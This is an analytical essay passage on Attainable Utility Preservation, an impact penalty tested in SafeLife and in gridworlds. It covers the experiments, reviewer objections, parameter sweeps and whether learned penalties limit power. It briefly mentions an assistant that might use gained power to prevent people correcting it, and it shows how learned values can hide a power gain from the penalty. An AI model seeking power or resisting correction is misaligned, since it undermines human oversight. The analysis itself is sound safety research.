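In the last 3.9 million steps, a new agent learns the task with the AUP reward. The penalty has a single auxiliary term, and both Q-values in it come from the auxiliary network, which no longer changes. The penalty weight λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. If λ were high from the start, an agent that hadn't yet learned to earn points would do best to always choose the no-op, which has no penalty. A slow rise lets the agent learn the task first and then look for a less destructive way of doing it.

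None of these stages uses information about green cells. But the agent trains for 1.1 million steps before the penalty first applies, and during that time it has no reason to spare anything. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP can make serious mistakes during training.

### Where the learned values depart from the definition

The Q-network estimates the auxiliary return under one policy trained for a million steps, not under the best possible policy. In the three-state example, a substitution of this kind reversed the order of the penalties. Turner and colleagues' curves of the auxiliary reward during training indicate whether the policy was improving, but not how far it was from the best possible policy, whose auxiliary return is unknown.

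The task agent also produces boards that were probably rare in the network's training, such as ones with gray cells all over the blue squares.

This version of AUP does not use inaction rollouts. Many green patterns collapse only some steps after the agent disturbs them, so the penalty covers the collapse only if the network has learned to predict it.

Some of the penalty probably comes from harmless movement. The pictures show a 25 × 25-cell window centered on the agent, so the number the encoder outputs can change when the agent takes a step, even if the board stays the same. The discount factor, 0.97, is also lower than in the gridworlds, so even with exact values, the penalty for a step the agent can immediately undo could be up to 3% of the largest possible penalty.

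Finally, without the scale from the 2019 version, λ has no fixed meaning. Turner and colleagues note that the auxiliary reward is not comparable across trials. If one encoder's outputs are twice as spread out as another's, the same λ penalizes the same behavior twice as much.

### Five kinds of agent on four tasks

The comparison includes two kinds of agent without a penalty. One uses PPO and the other uses DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network. The other three kinds all train with PPO and have different penalties:

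- AUP, as described above.
- AUP with a random projection. This version has no autoencoder, and its auxiliary reward is a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in the shrunken picture. It trains its Q-network for 1 million steps and learns the task for 4 million.
- A naive penalty, which is roughly the number of cells that differ from the start of the level.

In three of the four tasks, the agent adds cells. Append-still-easy is the basic version, append-still has more green cells, and append-spawn has spawners. In the fourth task, prune-still-easy, the agent removes red cells. For each task, Turner and colleagues generated four sets of eight levels and trained each kind of agent 18 times (15 times for DQN). They allowed 6 million steps for append-still. For append-spawn, they first trained the agents on append-still-easy.

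The table gives the results at the end of training. Percentages are relative to PPO without a penalty.

| Task | AUP | AUP with random projection | Naive penalty | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | 27.8% of the side effects, more reward | Side effects like DQN's, reward like the naive agent's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP | Slow to learn, but more reward than AUP in the end |
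| Prune-still-easy | About 75% of the side effects, similar reward | No different from PPO | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward | Similar reward |
| Append-still | 63% of the side effects, less reward | Slightly worse than AUP on both | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward | More reward than AUP |
| Append-spawn | 39% of the side effects, 111% of the reward | 52% of the side effects, reward like AUP's | Usually no reward at all | Very poor |

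AUP also learned quickly in append-still-easy. It had caught up with PPO by step 2.5 million, after 1.4 million steps on the task, whereas PPO took about 2 million steps to level off. An AUP run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for PPO.

AUP did less well in append-still. It earned less reward than PPO, and its episodes lasted about 780 steps on average, compared with 472 for PPO. SafeLife normally ends an episode after 1,000 steps, so many of AUP's episodes probably ran out of time. AUP may therefore have caused fewer side effects partly because it completed less of the task.

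The extra 11% reward in append-spawn is odd. A penalty can't increase the task reward of a policy that is already optimal for the task, so the increase must come from the way PPO learns. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may act as a shaping reward, an additional signal that guides the agent toward good behavior sooner. Designers normally need to know the task to build a shaping reward, but this penalty wasn't designed with the task in mind. The paper leaves the cause of the increase open.

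The random projection is hard to judge. The paper once describes its performance in append-spawn as extremely poor, but the table's figures come from the same paragraph, and the discussion describes the projection as working well there, so that description is probably a slip. The paper also lists a λ of 0.001 for the projection, whereas AUP's rises to 0.1. A sum over many pixels can be much larger than an encoder's output, which might justify the smaller weight. But if the penalty was too weak, the poor results on the other tasks are only weak evidence about random projections in general.

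### Why the naive penalty does well in static levels

The naive penalty beat AUP on side effects in prune-still-easy and append-still. This is unsurprising, because the agent causes every change in a static level. A count of changed cells then includes every green cell the agent has destroyed, so the naive agent trains on something very close to the side-effect score used to test it. Turner and colleagues note that the penalty and the score are strongly correlated in every task except append-spawn.

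The naive agent loses reward because the penalty also applies to harmless changes. If the agent pushes a crate out of the way, it is penalized until it puts the crate back, however easy that would be. An exact AUP penalty would be small for such a push.

The naive penalty fails completely when there are spawners. Wainwright and Eckersley had already tested a similar penalty on 100 levels per task that the agents hadn't trained on. The table below shows reward as a share of the available task reward and, in the last two columns, the disturbance of each kind of pattern as a share of the maximum.

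| Task | Weight of the naive penalty | Reward | Green patterns | Yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| Append-still | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| Append-spawn | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Append-spawn | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Prune-spawn | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Prune-spawn | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

(The yellow score is about 0.1 even if the agent does nothing, because the patterns are random.)

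In append-still, the penalty reduces damage to green patterns by 40% and reward by an eighth. In append-spawn, it reduces reward by 40% and prevents very little damage. The last row shows the worst result. New yellow cells keep appearing, and each counts as a change from the starting state, so the agent destroys the spawners to stop them. It also stays in the level almost until time runs out, because leaving would mean starting again in a new level where the spawners still work. This is the same starting-state problem as in the sushi restaurant.

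AUP avoids the problem because it compares two actions on the same board. Yellow cells already on the board affect both Q-values, and so should cells that will appear anyway, if the network has learned to expect them. So append-spawn, where AUP did well and the naive penalty was useless, is a better test of AUP than the three static tasks.

It is unclear why AUP did so much better in append-spawn than in prune-still-easy, which looks like the easier task. Turner and colleagues list this as an open question in an online summary. Tuning may partly explain the gap. They chose all their settings on append-still-easy and used them unchanged on the other tasks. Append-still is the same task with more green cells, and the append-spawn agents spent their first 2 million steps of task training on append-still-easy. Prune-still-easy is the only task of a different kind, and AUP reduced side effects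 least there.

### Eight levels at a time

Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, and the encoder and Q-network had also been trained on those levels. The main comparison therefore shows that AUP can reduce side effects on training levels, but it doesn't show how well the learned penalty works on a board that is new to both networks. In a separate parameter sweep on append-still-easy, some runs used a new level in every episode, and AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO.

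Results also varied a lot from one set of eight levels to another. For that sweep, Turner and colleagues reran AUP's default settings on append-still-easy with three sets of levels, and its side effects were just over half of PPO's, up from 27.8% in the main comparison. The 18 runs per task come from only four sets of levels, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 independent runs would be.

A more basic limit is that there is no exact penalty to compare against, so nobody can separate errors in the learned values from faults in the penalty's definition. This makes both good and bad results hard to explain. If AUP removes only a quarter of the side effects in prune-still-easy, the Q-network may be inaccurate, the encoder's number may have little to do with green cells, or even exact AUP may allow the damage.

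### What the reviewers asked

The reviewers of the paper by Turner and colleagues raised several of these points before publication. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published the authors' replies. The reviews concern an earlier draft, so some of their figures differ from those in the published paper.

One reviewer asked whether the test levels were new and whether AUP had an unfair data advantage. The authors confirmed that they had tested on the training levels. They said AUP had no data advantage because its 5 million steps include those spent on the autoencoder and the Q-network. That seems right, and if anything, AUP has less time than PPO to learn the task.

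The same reviewer asked whether longer training would lead the agent to exploit flaws in its single auxiliary reward and cause more side effects. In reply, the authors trained three AUP agents per task for 15 million steps instead of 5 million. The side-effect score fell by 24% in append-still-easy, 53% in append-still and 12% in prune-still-easy, but rose by 17% in append-spawn. They concluded that AUP does not overfit, which is consistent with the results on three of the four tasks.

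The reply gives no figures for PPO after 15 million steps, and PPO may also improve with more training. When Burden and colleagues trained PPO without any penalty on a wide range of append-still levels, its normalized side-effect score fell from 0.324 after 5 million steps to 0.241 after 10 million, and was 0.243 after 30 million. Some of AUP's improvement may therefore come from longer training on the task, and its advantage over PPO at 5 million steps might shrink if both trained for longer.

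At a reviewer's suggestion, the authors also tried using the task reward as the auxiliary reward. The agent earned about as much reward as PPO and caused about as many side effects. Their explanation is that changes in the agent's ability to earn task reward had little to do with damage to green patterns. This shows that penalizing changes in learned values does not always reduce side effects.

Two reviewers asked for comparisons with other penalties, such as relative reachability or AUP with a random reward for every state. The authors replied that neither was remotely viable in SafeLife. They knew of a team that had tried to train agents to preserve reachability and had found even the append-still-easy task far too hard. A reviewer also proposed methods that train an agent to obey explicit constraints. The final paper doesn't test any, and argues that designers can't list every constraint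 any more than they can list every side effect. That is a fair objection to using such methods in practice, but a comparison would still have shown how much damage an agent can avoid when told what to avoid.

The final paper added DQN because a reviewer wanted a second learning algorithm. But the DQN agent has no penalty, so the experiments still test AUP only with PPO.

One reviewer doubted that a lower score means much in practice. The draft reported 46% of PPO's side effects on append-spawn, and the reviewer found it hard to say what that would correspond to in a more realistic environment. The authors answered that an agent with half the score disturbs about half as many green cells. This explains the score, but not how the result carries over to other environments. The reviewer also noticed that several of the learning curves overlapped heavily.

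Another reviewer worried about environments that have no obvious no-op or where long random exploration would be impractical. The final paper mentions the lack of a no-op in some environments and the extra training required for separate auxiliary networks as open problems.

The reviewers of the paper by Turner and colleagues eventually agreed that the experimental results were significant and novel, but they found the theory unclear and of little help in understanding the experiments.

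### Later work in SafeLife

As of December 2026, no one, including AUP's inventors, appears to have published a replication of it in SafeLife. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the 2020 study as a chapter. Its introduction describes AUP as scaling to complex environments "without sacrificing performance on the intended task", which is true of three tasks but not of append-still.

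A public test on unseen levels has existed since October 2020, when Wainwright (2020), in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, announced a public benchmark. According to Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, the benchmark's home page, an agent encounters each training level only once and then plays 100 fixed levels ten times each. The benchmark combines the results into one number:

$$75 \times \text{reward} + 25 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200 \times \text{side effects}$$

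Reward and side effects are fractions between 0 and about 1, and length is the average number of steps. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and people with some practice score in the low to mid 90s. The averages that Wainwright and Eckersley reported for plain PPO in 2019 would give scores of about 23 in prune-spawn and −15 in append-spawn, so on append-spawn, the harder task, PPO would have scored lower than an agent that does nothing. Turner and colleagues report side effects in raw points, so their results can't be converted to this scale.

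The benchmark page mentions that AUP had recently been applied to SafeLife. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, a report on early runs by the company that hosts the leaderboard, still lists AUP and relative reachability among the ideas to try. The agents in those runs had no such penalty. After 6 million steps, the append agent was collecting only about 30% of the available reward.

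Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, did test on 100 unseen levels, but with a different method. They trained a second, "safe" agent only to keep the environment's step-by-step impact penalty low. The main agent then learned the task with an extra penalty for actions the safe agent would be unlikely to choose. A safe agent trained on one task could also guide the main agent on others without further training. On most tasks, this did about as well as subtracting the impact penalty directly from the reward. It did better in prune levels with spawners, where the agent penalized directly for impact barely acted and never learned the task.

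We can't tell from these results how AUP would do on the same levels. Miret and colleagues cite AUP but don't run it. Their safe agent also learns from an impact signal that the environment supplies, while AUP has to build its penalty from the agent's own experience. They used the 100 test levels to pick the best version of each agent during training, so their scores are probably a little too good.

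Burden and colleagues tested DQN and PPO without a penalty on 13,000 episodes at 13 levels of difficulty. DQN after 5 million steps had the lowest average side-effect score, 0.229, but completed only 4.3% of the levels. PPO after 30 million steps completed 71% with a score of 0.243. PPO's side effects were highest in episodes where it earned a middling reward, and low where it earned almost none or nearly all of the reward. Burden and colleagues suspect that in the middling episodes the agent only partly knows what to do. If so, a penalty could appear to work simply by moving an agent out of that middle range, because the agent either learns the task better or gives up.

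## Random auxiliary rewards and training budget: what the parameter sweeps show

The SafeLife agents had a single auxiliary reward, the output of an encoder that was not trained to detect any particular feature. Its success is a little surprising, because such a reward has no particular connection to green cells, just as the 30 random rewards in the gridworlds had no connection to boxes or vases.

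### Why a few random rewards might be enough

Turner and colleagues gave the basic argument in 2019. Seemingly unrelated goals often depend on the same circumstances. For example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, whatever they want to do there. If the optimal values of different reward functions also rise and fall together, an agent that stays able to pursue a few arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one.

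Part of the reason is mathematical. For a fixed policy, let the matrix P hold the probability of getting from each state to each other state in one step. The values of all the states under a reward R are then

$$V = R + \gamma P R + \gamma^2 P^2 R + \dots$$

Auxiliary rewards differ only in R. If each step multiplies a component of R by μ, the values contain that component multiplied by 1/(1 − γμ). At γ = 0.97, the SafeLife setting, this multiplier is 33 for a component that never fades (μ = 1) and 1.9 for one that halves at every step (μ = 0.5). Irreversible changes produce differences that never fade. For example, if boards with a green pattern have a higher average reward than boards without it, the agent loses that difference at every step after the pattern dies.

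*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) proves a related result, that when an agent learns to predict random reward signals, its representation converges to a subspace that depends on the environment's transition probabilities. Neither result quite covers AUP, because the exact penalty uses the best policy for each reward, and those policies differ.

In the three-state example, suppose each reward function gives A, B and D independent random rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and exact values. If A or B has the highest reward, the average penalty is 3.2 for the irreversible drop into D and 0.34 for the reversible move to B. If D has the highest reward, which happens in a third of draws, dropping into D is the best plan and both penalties average about 0.3. Over all draws, the average penalty is 2.26 for the drop and 0.33 for the move. A single random reward function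 gives the move the larger penalty 20% of the time, but with five reward functions the chance falls to roughly 1%.

Turner and colleagues (2020) suspected that a similar correlation explains why one auxiliary reward was enough in SafeLife: destroying patterns lowers the optimal value of many reward functions, and so probably of any given one. A reviewer of the draft objected that this explanation confused variation between rewards with variation between actions. The objection matters because an agent with one auxiliary reward uses it to judge every action. Even if each harmful action lowers the value of most rewards, one reward is enough only if most of the harmful actions lower the value of that particular reward.

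### Sampling error and learning error

The blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes the gridworld penalty as a Monte Carlo estimate, in which an average over a few random rewards approximates the average over all possible ones. If the penalty has standard deviation σ across rewards, the standard error with N independent rewards is σ/√N, so halving it takes four times as many rewards. For the drop into D, σ is 2.24, about as large as the average penalty, and the standard error is 1.0 with five rewards and 0.41 with 30.

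The square-root rule requires independent draws. If the penalties from any two rewards have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

which never falls below ρσ², however many rewards the designer adds. High correlation is good news if the rewards come from a broad distribution, because then one draw represents the rest. But rewards can also agree with each other because they all come from the same narrow family. In that case their agreement says little about the goals outside the family, which may include the one the designer cares about.

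Each extra reward also needs its own Q-function, with its own learning error. In the gridworlds, the extra Q-functions required almost no additional experience. Q-learning can learn about one goal while the agent pursues another, so a single stream of experience was enough to train all 30 tables. However, it left the same gaps in every table, which averaging can't fill. PPO learns from the behavior of the policy it is training, so each auxiliary reward in SafeLife needed its own policy and its own stream of experience.

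Under the bound from Li and colleagues, error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so if a designer divides a fixed number of steps among N rewards, each Q-function's error is √N times as large as it would be with one reward. Averaging cancels the random part of this increase, but not the upward bias from taking absolute values. With one reward and errors of standard deviation 1, a harmless action had an average penalty of 1.13. Four rewards sharing the same steps would double the errors and raise that penalty to 2.26, which is as large as the exact average penalty for the drop.

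Designers could avoid some of this computation by learning the Q-functions together. *Accelerating Multi-Task Temporal Difference Learning under Low-Rank Representation* (2025) notes that computation grows linearly with the number of tasks when they are learned separately, and exploits cases where the values of many tasks are combinations of a few underlying ones. *A Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Value Functions in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar assumption about Q-functions and fits them all in one model. If optimal values are as correlated as AUP requires, this approach should work well for auxiliary rewards too. Turner and colleagues trained their auxiliary Q-functions separately, but suggested that an off-policy method could train the auxiliary and task policies at the same time.

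### Five rewards in Options, one in SafeLife

In 2019, Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary rewards for the model-free agent and found that five were enough in Options, the box level. They took this as support for the correlation argument. They reasoned that if values were uncorrelated, one would have to draw an enormous number of rewards to find one resembling "don't have side effects". Adding rewards also reduced side effects without hurting task performance.

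The evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the three-state example, five draws are nearly always enough, and none has to resemble a rule against side effects, because the average only has to rank two actions correctly. Much the same is true of Options.

Turner and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2022, measuring how an agent with 20 random rewards did on 1,000 others. AUP's median advantage was 10.27 in Options and −0.03 in Damage. The 20 rewards were therefore a good stand-in for the others in Options but, for the typical reward, no help in Damage.

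According to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, the worry before SafeLife was that larger, more serious environments might need exponentially more auxiliary rewards. Options had significantly more states than the other gridworlds, and its performance suffered most when there were few rewards. If AUP works by keeping track of which states remain reachable, an environment with a billion states should need a great many rewards.

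In SafeLife, however, AUP did well with one auxiliary reward and poorly with more than two. Turner and colleagues had expected more rewards to help, as they had in the gridworlds, and listed the result as an open question. Turner still called the result surprising in his 2022 dissertation. There is no accepted rule for choosing the number of rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which uses AUP, defines it with a finite set of auxiliary rewards that the designer supplies.

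The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because "enough" meant different things in each. Options has one side effect, which the agent either causes or avoids, while SafeLife adds up the damage to many green patterns. A reward that registers only half of the patterns could halve the SafeLife score and count as a success, but registering the side effect in only half of the Options trials would mean failing the other half. By the gridworld standard, one reward was not enough in SafeLife either, since the agents still caused 28% to 75% of PPO's side effects.

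### Rewards that a network can learn

The two environments also used different kinds of reward. The gridworlds gave every state its own random reward. An agent can't learn such rewards in SafeLife, because a million steps cover at most 0.1% of a billion states, and the rewards in those states don't help a network predict the others. The learned value of a board would mostly depend on which boards the agent had seen.

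Random rewards would give a poor side-effect penalty even if their values were computed exactly. If an agent can stay in any of n states indefinitely, and we ignore the time it takes to reach them, its optimal value is proportional to the highest of n random numbers, which averages n/(n + 1) of the largest possible value. An irreversible action that cuts 100 reachable states to 50 therefore loses about 1% of the largest possible value on average, and one that cuts a billion to half a billion loses about one part in a billion. The penalty for ordinary steps doesn't shrink as the number of states grows, because each step still changes the next few rewards, and at γ = 0.97 a single reward can be worth up to 3% of the largest possible value. The exact penalty would therefore be almost entirely a penalty on moving around. Adding more random rewards wouldn't help, because it would only estimate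 the same average penalty more accurately.

The encoder gives similar rewards to boards that look alike, so the network can apply what it learns on one board to others. When the encoder outputs several numbers, the auxiliary reward is their weighted sum, with random weights between 0 and 1. The earliest SafeLife version, described in the blog post, used 16 numbers and one such sum.

The random projection gives pixels only positive weights, so it partly measures how bright the picture is. This makes it easy to learn but not necessarily informative. Turner and colleagues suggest that its results in append-still-easy are weak because the encoder's number may provide more structure.

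Random rewards were attractive because a reward drawn separately for every state could in principle favor any state. Both methods give up that breadth, since a weighted sum of a few features can only favor boards with more or less of those features. Damage that leaves the features unchanged has no effect on the reward.

### What the SafeLife sweep varied

Turner and colleagues ran their parameter sweep on append-still-easy, the task they had also used to tune the default settings. For each setting, they trained five runs on each of three sets of levels and averaged the results over the last 100 episodes. In the table, the first value in each row is the default, and latent size is how many numbers the encoder outputs.

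| What varied | Values | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Final penalty weight λ | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 | More cautious at 0.5; at higher weights the agent stopped moving |
| Number of auxiliary rewards | 1, 2, 4, 8 | One did well; more than two did poorly |
| Latent size | 1, 4, 16, 64 | Larger sizes mostly went with more side effects |
| Number of levels | 8, 16, 32, unlimited | More levels went with more side effects |

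The sweeps covered every combination of latent size and number of levels, but varied λ and the number of rewards only one at a time. That makes 22 settings and 330 runs, plus the PPO runs.

With the default settings, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of PPO's side effects, whereas it caused 27.8% of them in the main comparison. This gap presumably comes from differences in the levels, random seeds and averaging, so a difference between two settings means little if they used different levels. Settings with the same number of levels used the same three sets of levels, so the results for λ, latent size and number of rewards are more trustworthy than the result for number of levels.

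Even with its worst latent size, AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO at every number of levels, so the penalty's benefit on this task doesn't depend on one particular choice of encoder.

The agent freezes at high λ, as expected with a noisy penalty, so a low side-effect score at λ = 5 is not an achievement. An exact penalty can also freeze an agent if its weight is high enough, so we can't tell from the freezing alone how large the errors are. A reviewer of the draft by Turner and colleagues noticed that side effects increased with λ, and that the default setting had a score of about zero in the sweep but not in the main comparison. In the published version, AUP becomes more cautious when λ rises to 0.5.

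### Did the extra rewards add new goals?

Extra rewards may have failed to help because the sweep over the number of rewards kept the latent size at its default of 1. At that size, the auxiliary reward is the encoder's output, so two, four or eight rewards would all be the same reward, or at most positive multiples of it, which have the same best policy. If so, the agent with eight rewards had eight networks for the same goal, ρ is 1 in the variance formula, and adding rewards doesn't reduce the sampling error.

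This explains why using more rewards didn't improve performance, but not why it made performance worse. Each reward got its own million training steps, so adding rewards didn't reduce the training for any one network. Averaging several estimates of the same quantity should, if anything, make the penalty steadier. The networks may have learned different policies for the same reward, so that the average described no single policy. The result may also be due to chance, since it comes from three sets of levels. Neither explanation is very satisfying, and Turner and colleagues hoped that a better understanding of what the Q-networks had learned would help explain the result.

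A larger latent size would have made the rewards differ, but they could still have been strongly correlated. If the encoder has many outputs that vary independently and by similar amounts, two weighted sums of them with random weights between 0 and 1 have a correlation of about 0.75, because none of the weights can be negative. If the penalties were also correlated at 0.75, using eight rewards instead of one would reduce the sampling error by about 12%, compared with 65% if they were independent. Allowing negative weights would make the rewards more varied without adding networks. The sweep didn't include any setting with both several rewards and a latent size above 1, so it didn't test whether more varied rewards improve the penalty in SafeLife.

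### A richer reward and a worse estimate

In the sweep, larger latent spaces mostly made results worse, even though an encoder that outputs 64 numbers can record details of the board that one number can't. Turner and colleagues think the larger spaces made the auxiliary reward harder to learn, which presumably left the agent with a poor Q-function.

A reviewer of the paper by Turner and colleagues pointed out that if a larger latent space both changes the reward and makes the Q-function less accurate, the sweep can't separate the two effects. A reward defined on a 64-dimensional latent space might give an excellent penalty if the agent knew its exact Q-values, or it might be a bad measure of side effects even then, for example because it responds to every trivial change on the board. The sweep would produce the same result in either case.

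The evidence that the larger rewards were learned badly is indirect. It consists of curves showing how much auxiliary reward the agent collected during training. Since the rewards have different scales, only the slopes can be compared. A flat curve may mean that the agent failed to learn, or that it can hardly influence the reward, in which case the best policy would collect about as much as a random one. The sum of 64 features could easily be a reward of this second kind.

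With unlimited levels, a latent size of 16 reduced side effects substantially without reducing reward, but with a latent size of 1, reward fell as the number of levels rose. Turner and colleagues speculate that one number can't properly describe many levels, so the auxiliary reward becomes noisier and harder to learn. If so, the best latent size would depend on how varied the levels are, which seems plausible. In the draft, they had attributed the decline to PPO's poor generalization, but a reviewer objected that PPO without a penalty didn't get significantly worse with more levels. That objection supports the new explanation, since it suggests that the penalty causes the decline.

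### Evidence on the training budget

The sweep trained every Q-network for a million steps. No later SafeLife study appears to have varied this budget either, so the evidence about its effect is only indirect.

A million steps is probably too few to learn the best possible auxiliary policy. PPO needed about two million to level off on append-still-easy, and there is no obvious reason why maximizing the encoder's output should take half as many. But a penalty based on a half-trained policy did reduce side effects, so some benefit seems possible without near-optimal values.

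Adding levels also reduces the agent's experience in each one. A million auxiliary steps come to 125,000 per level with eight levels and 31,250 with 32. The encoder's random exploration falls in the same proportion, from 12,500 steps per level to 3,125. Side effects rose with the number of levels, which is consistent with the auxiliary values being undertrained. But the agent also had less practice at the task in each level, and the encoder had to compress more kinds of board into one number, either of which could also explain the increase.

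Turner and colleagues did runs of 15 million steps for the reviewers, but these don't show the effect of training the auxiliary network for longer, because it stays fixed during the task training that the runs extended. In the gridworlds, they plotted performance over all 6,000 episodes, but the agent was learning its auxiliary tables and its AUP table at the same time, so an improvement could come from either.

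### An experiment that could separate the causes

The simplest way to separate the effect of the reward from that of its Q-function's quality is to use an environment where exact values can be computed. The 2022 gridworlds would work, but a small Game of Life board would be closer to SafeLife. A board of 4 × 5 cells, each alive or dead, has 2²⁰ patterns. With 20 positions for the agent, there are about 21 million states, few enough for a computer to find the exact value of each.

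On such a board, one could train encoders with latent sizes from 1 to 64 and give each resulting reward to two groups of agents, one using exact auxiliary Q-values and the other using values learned in, say, 250,000, 1 million, 4 million or 16 million steps. If the 64-number rewards prevent as many side effects as the one-number rewards when the values are exact, learning error caused the problem, and a larger budget should reduce it. If the 64-number rewards still do worse with exact values, they are worse measures of side effects.

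Testing the effect of the number of rewards requires a separate comparison between eight networks trained on the same reward and eight each trained on a different one. The first group would show the effect of averaging over networks alone, and any further improvement in the second would come from the additional rewards.

Exact values can't be computed in full SafeLife, but one can still vary the auxiliary budget while keeping the encoder, the levels and the 3.9 million steps of task training the same. With ten sets of levels, five runs on each and the four budgets above, this would take around 3,000 hours on the original study's GPUs. It would also help to save a few hundred boards and, without training a task agent, record the penalty on each for destroying a green pattern and for taking a harmless step. If noise in the Q-network is the main problem, the penalty for harmless steps should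 fall as the budget grows, while the penalty for destroying patterns should stay about the same.

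## Whether a learned penalty tracks power

Those measurements would show what the SafeLife penalty responds to, but not whether such a penalty limits an agent's power, which was the larger hope for AUP. In the introduction to a dissertation on avoiding power-seeking, Turner acknowledges having no reliable way to prevent it.

### From the penalty to power

With exact values, one line connects AUP to power in the sense of average optimal value, because an average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average:

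$$\mathbb{E}_R\left|Q_R^*(s,a) - Q_R^*(s,\varnothing)\right| \;\ge\; \left|\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[Q_R^*(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_R\left[Q_R^*(s,\varnothing)\right]\right|$$

The left side is the AUP penalty averaged over random reward functions, before multiplying by λ. The right side is how much the action changes the agent's average optimal value, compared with doing nothing. An action with a small average penalty therefore can't change the agent's power much. *Attainable Utility Preservation* mentions this bound in a footnote to justify treating AUP as mainly a penalty on changes in power.

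An action can have a large penalty and leave power almost unchanged. The table below compares the penalty and the change in power in the three-state example, where each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

| Action in A | Average penalty | Change in average optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Move to B | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Drop into D | 2.26 | −2.03 |

Lost power accounts for most of the penalty for the drop, but less than a third of the penalty for the move. Moving to B helps with goals that favor B and hurts with goals that favor A. These gains and losses cancel in the average over goals, but not in the penalty. For the same reason, an agent that swaps a red key for an equally useful blue one gets a penalty even though its power doesn't change.

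Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, refine average optimal value into a measure they write in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

POWER leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control, and rescales the rest so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, POWER is 0.75 in A, 0.74 in B and 0.50 in D.

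These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. An average always produces a ranking, but the ranking may reflect little more than the distribution the designer chose. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem when one state's options include a copy of another's. They prove that the state with more options then has at least as much POWER for most ways of reassigning the rewards among the states. This result applies to A and D, because an agent in A can also stay where it is forever and has other options too, but it doesn't apply to two keys that open different doors.

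### One reward, and learned values

The inequality follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any Q-values. With n auxiliary rewards, the penalty is at least the absolute change in their average value. With a single reward, as in SafeLife, the two sides are equal, and "power" means the agent's ability to collect that reward.

Power measured with a single reward function can differ from power in the broader sense. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward function in the distribution rewards the agent for being in a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER of any state. The earlier auxiliary reward that favors D was almost as misleading, because it gave the drop a penalty of 0.63 although the drop lowers average optimal value by 2.03. A penalty with one reward limits power in the broader sense only if the value of that reward rises and falls with the values of most others.

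A penalty computed from learned Q-values limits changes in the average learned value. If each learned value is within ε of the exact one, the true change in the average can exceed the learned penalty by at most 2ε, but ε is unknown in SafeLife.

Learning error affects the two sides of the inequality differently. In the earlier noise example, the expected penalty for an action with no effect stays at 1.13 however many auxiliary rewards the designer uses. If the agent averaged the differences over 30 rewards and then took the absolute value, the expected penalty would be about 0.21. That version would estimate the change in power better, but it wouldn't penalize an action that destroys some options and creates equally valuable ones.

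Turner tested something similar with exact values in Options and Damage, leaving out the absolute value, and the agents behaved exactly as they did with ordinary AUP. This is puzzling because the formula printed in the dissertation penalizes gains in average optimal value and rewards losses, so it should encourage the agent to push the box into the corner. The code may have used a different sign.

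The dissertation's theory of side effects rewards gains in power, which AUP penalizes. For an assistant that will learn its true objective only later, Turner derives an objective that penalizes having less average optimal value than inaction would have left and gives a bonus for having more. Such an assistant should gain power when it can. Turner warns that this may be a bad idea if the assistant could use its power to prevent people from correcting it. The theory therefore supports AUP's penalty on losses, while the penalty on gains rests on the separate worry about shutdown and correction.

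### A key that the learner doesn't know how to use

Learned values can completely hide a gain in power. Suppose state A of the three-state example contains a key, and taking it uses one step. An agent with the key can go from A through a door into a room where the auxiliary reward is 1 per step, and stay there. As before, the reward is 0.2 in A, 0.8 in B and 0.5 in D, and γ is 0.9.

Staying in the room for good is worth 10, so being in A with the key is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. Taking the key is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.48. This is the best plan for an agent in A without the key, so waiting a step first is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 8.48 = 7.83. The exact penalty for taking the key is the difference between the last two values, 0.65.

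If a learner has carried the key around but has never used the door, its best plan is to go to B and stay there, with or without the key. Taking the key and waiting both have a learned value of 6.86, so the penalty for taking the key is zero, even though the key lets the agent into the best room in the environment.

Even the exact penalty is low, because an agent that waits can still take the key one step later. If this were its last chance, waiting would be worth only 6.86 and the penalty would be 1.62. Part of the gain comes from a reward function that happens to favor the room. With independent random rewards for the four places, taking the key raises average optimal value by about 0.08, or by 0.41 if the agent has only one chance to take it. The key adds options and removes none, so the average penalty here equals the change in average optimal value.

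If the learner's table still has an initial value of 0 for going through the door, that step looks like a loss of 6.86. The penalty then strongly discourages the agent from using its new power but does nothing to stop it from acquiring that power.

### Is the learner wrong?

Whether a penalty of zero is a mistake depends on what the learned values are supposed to describe.

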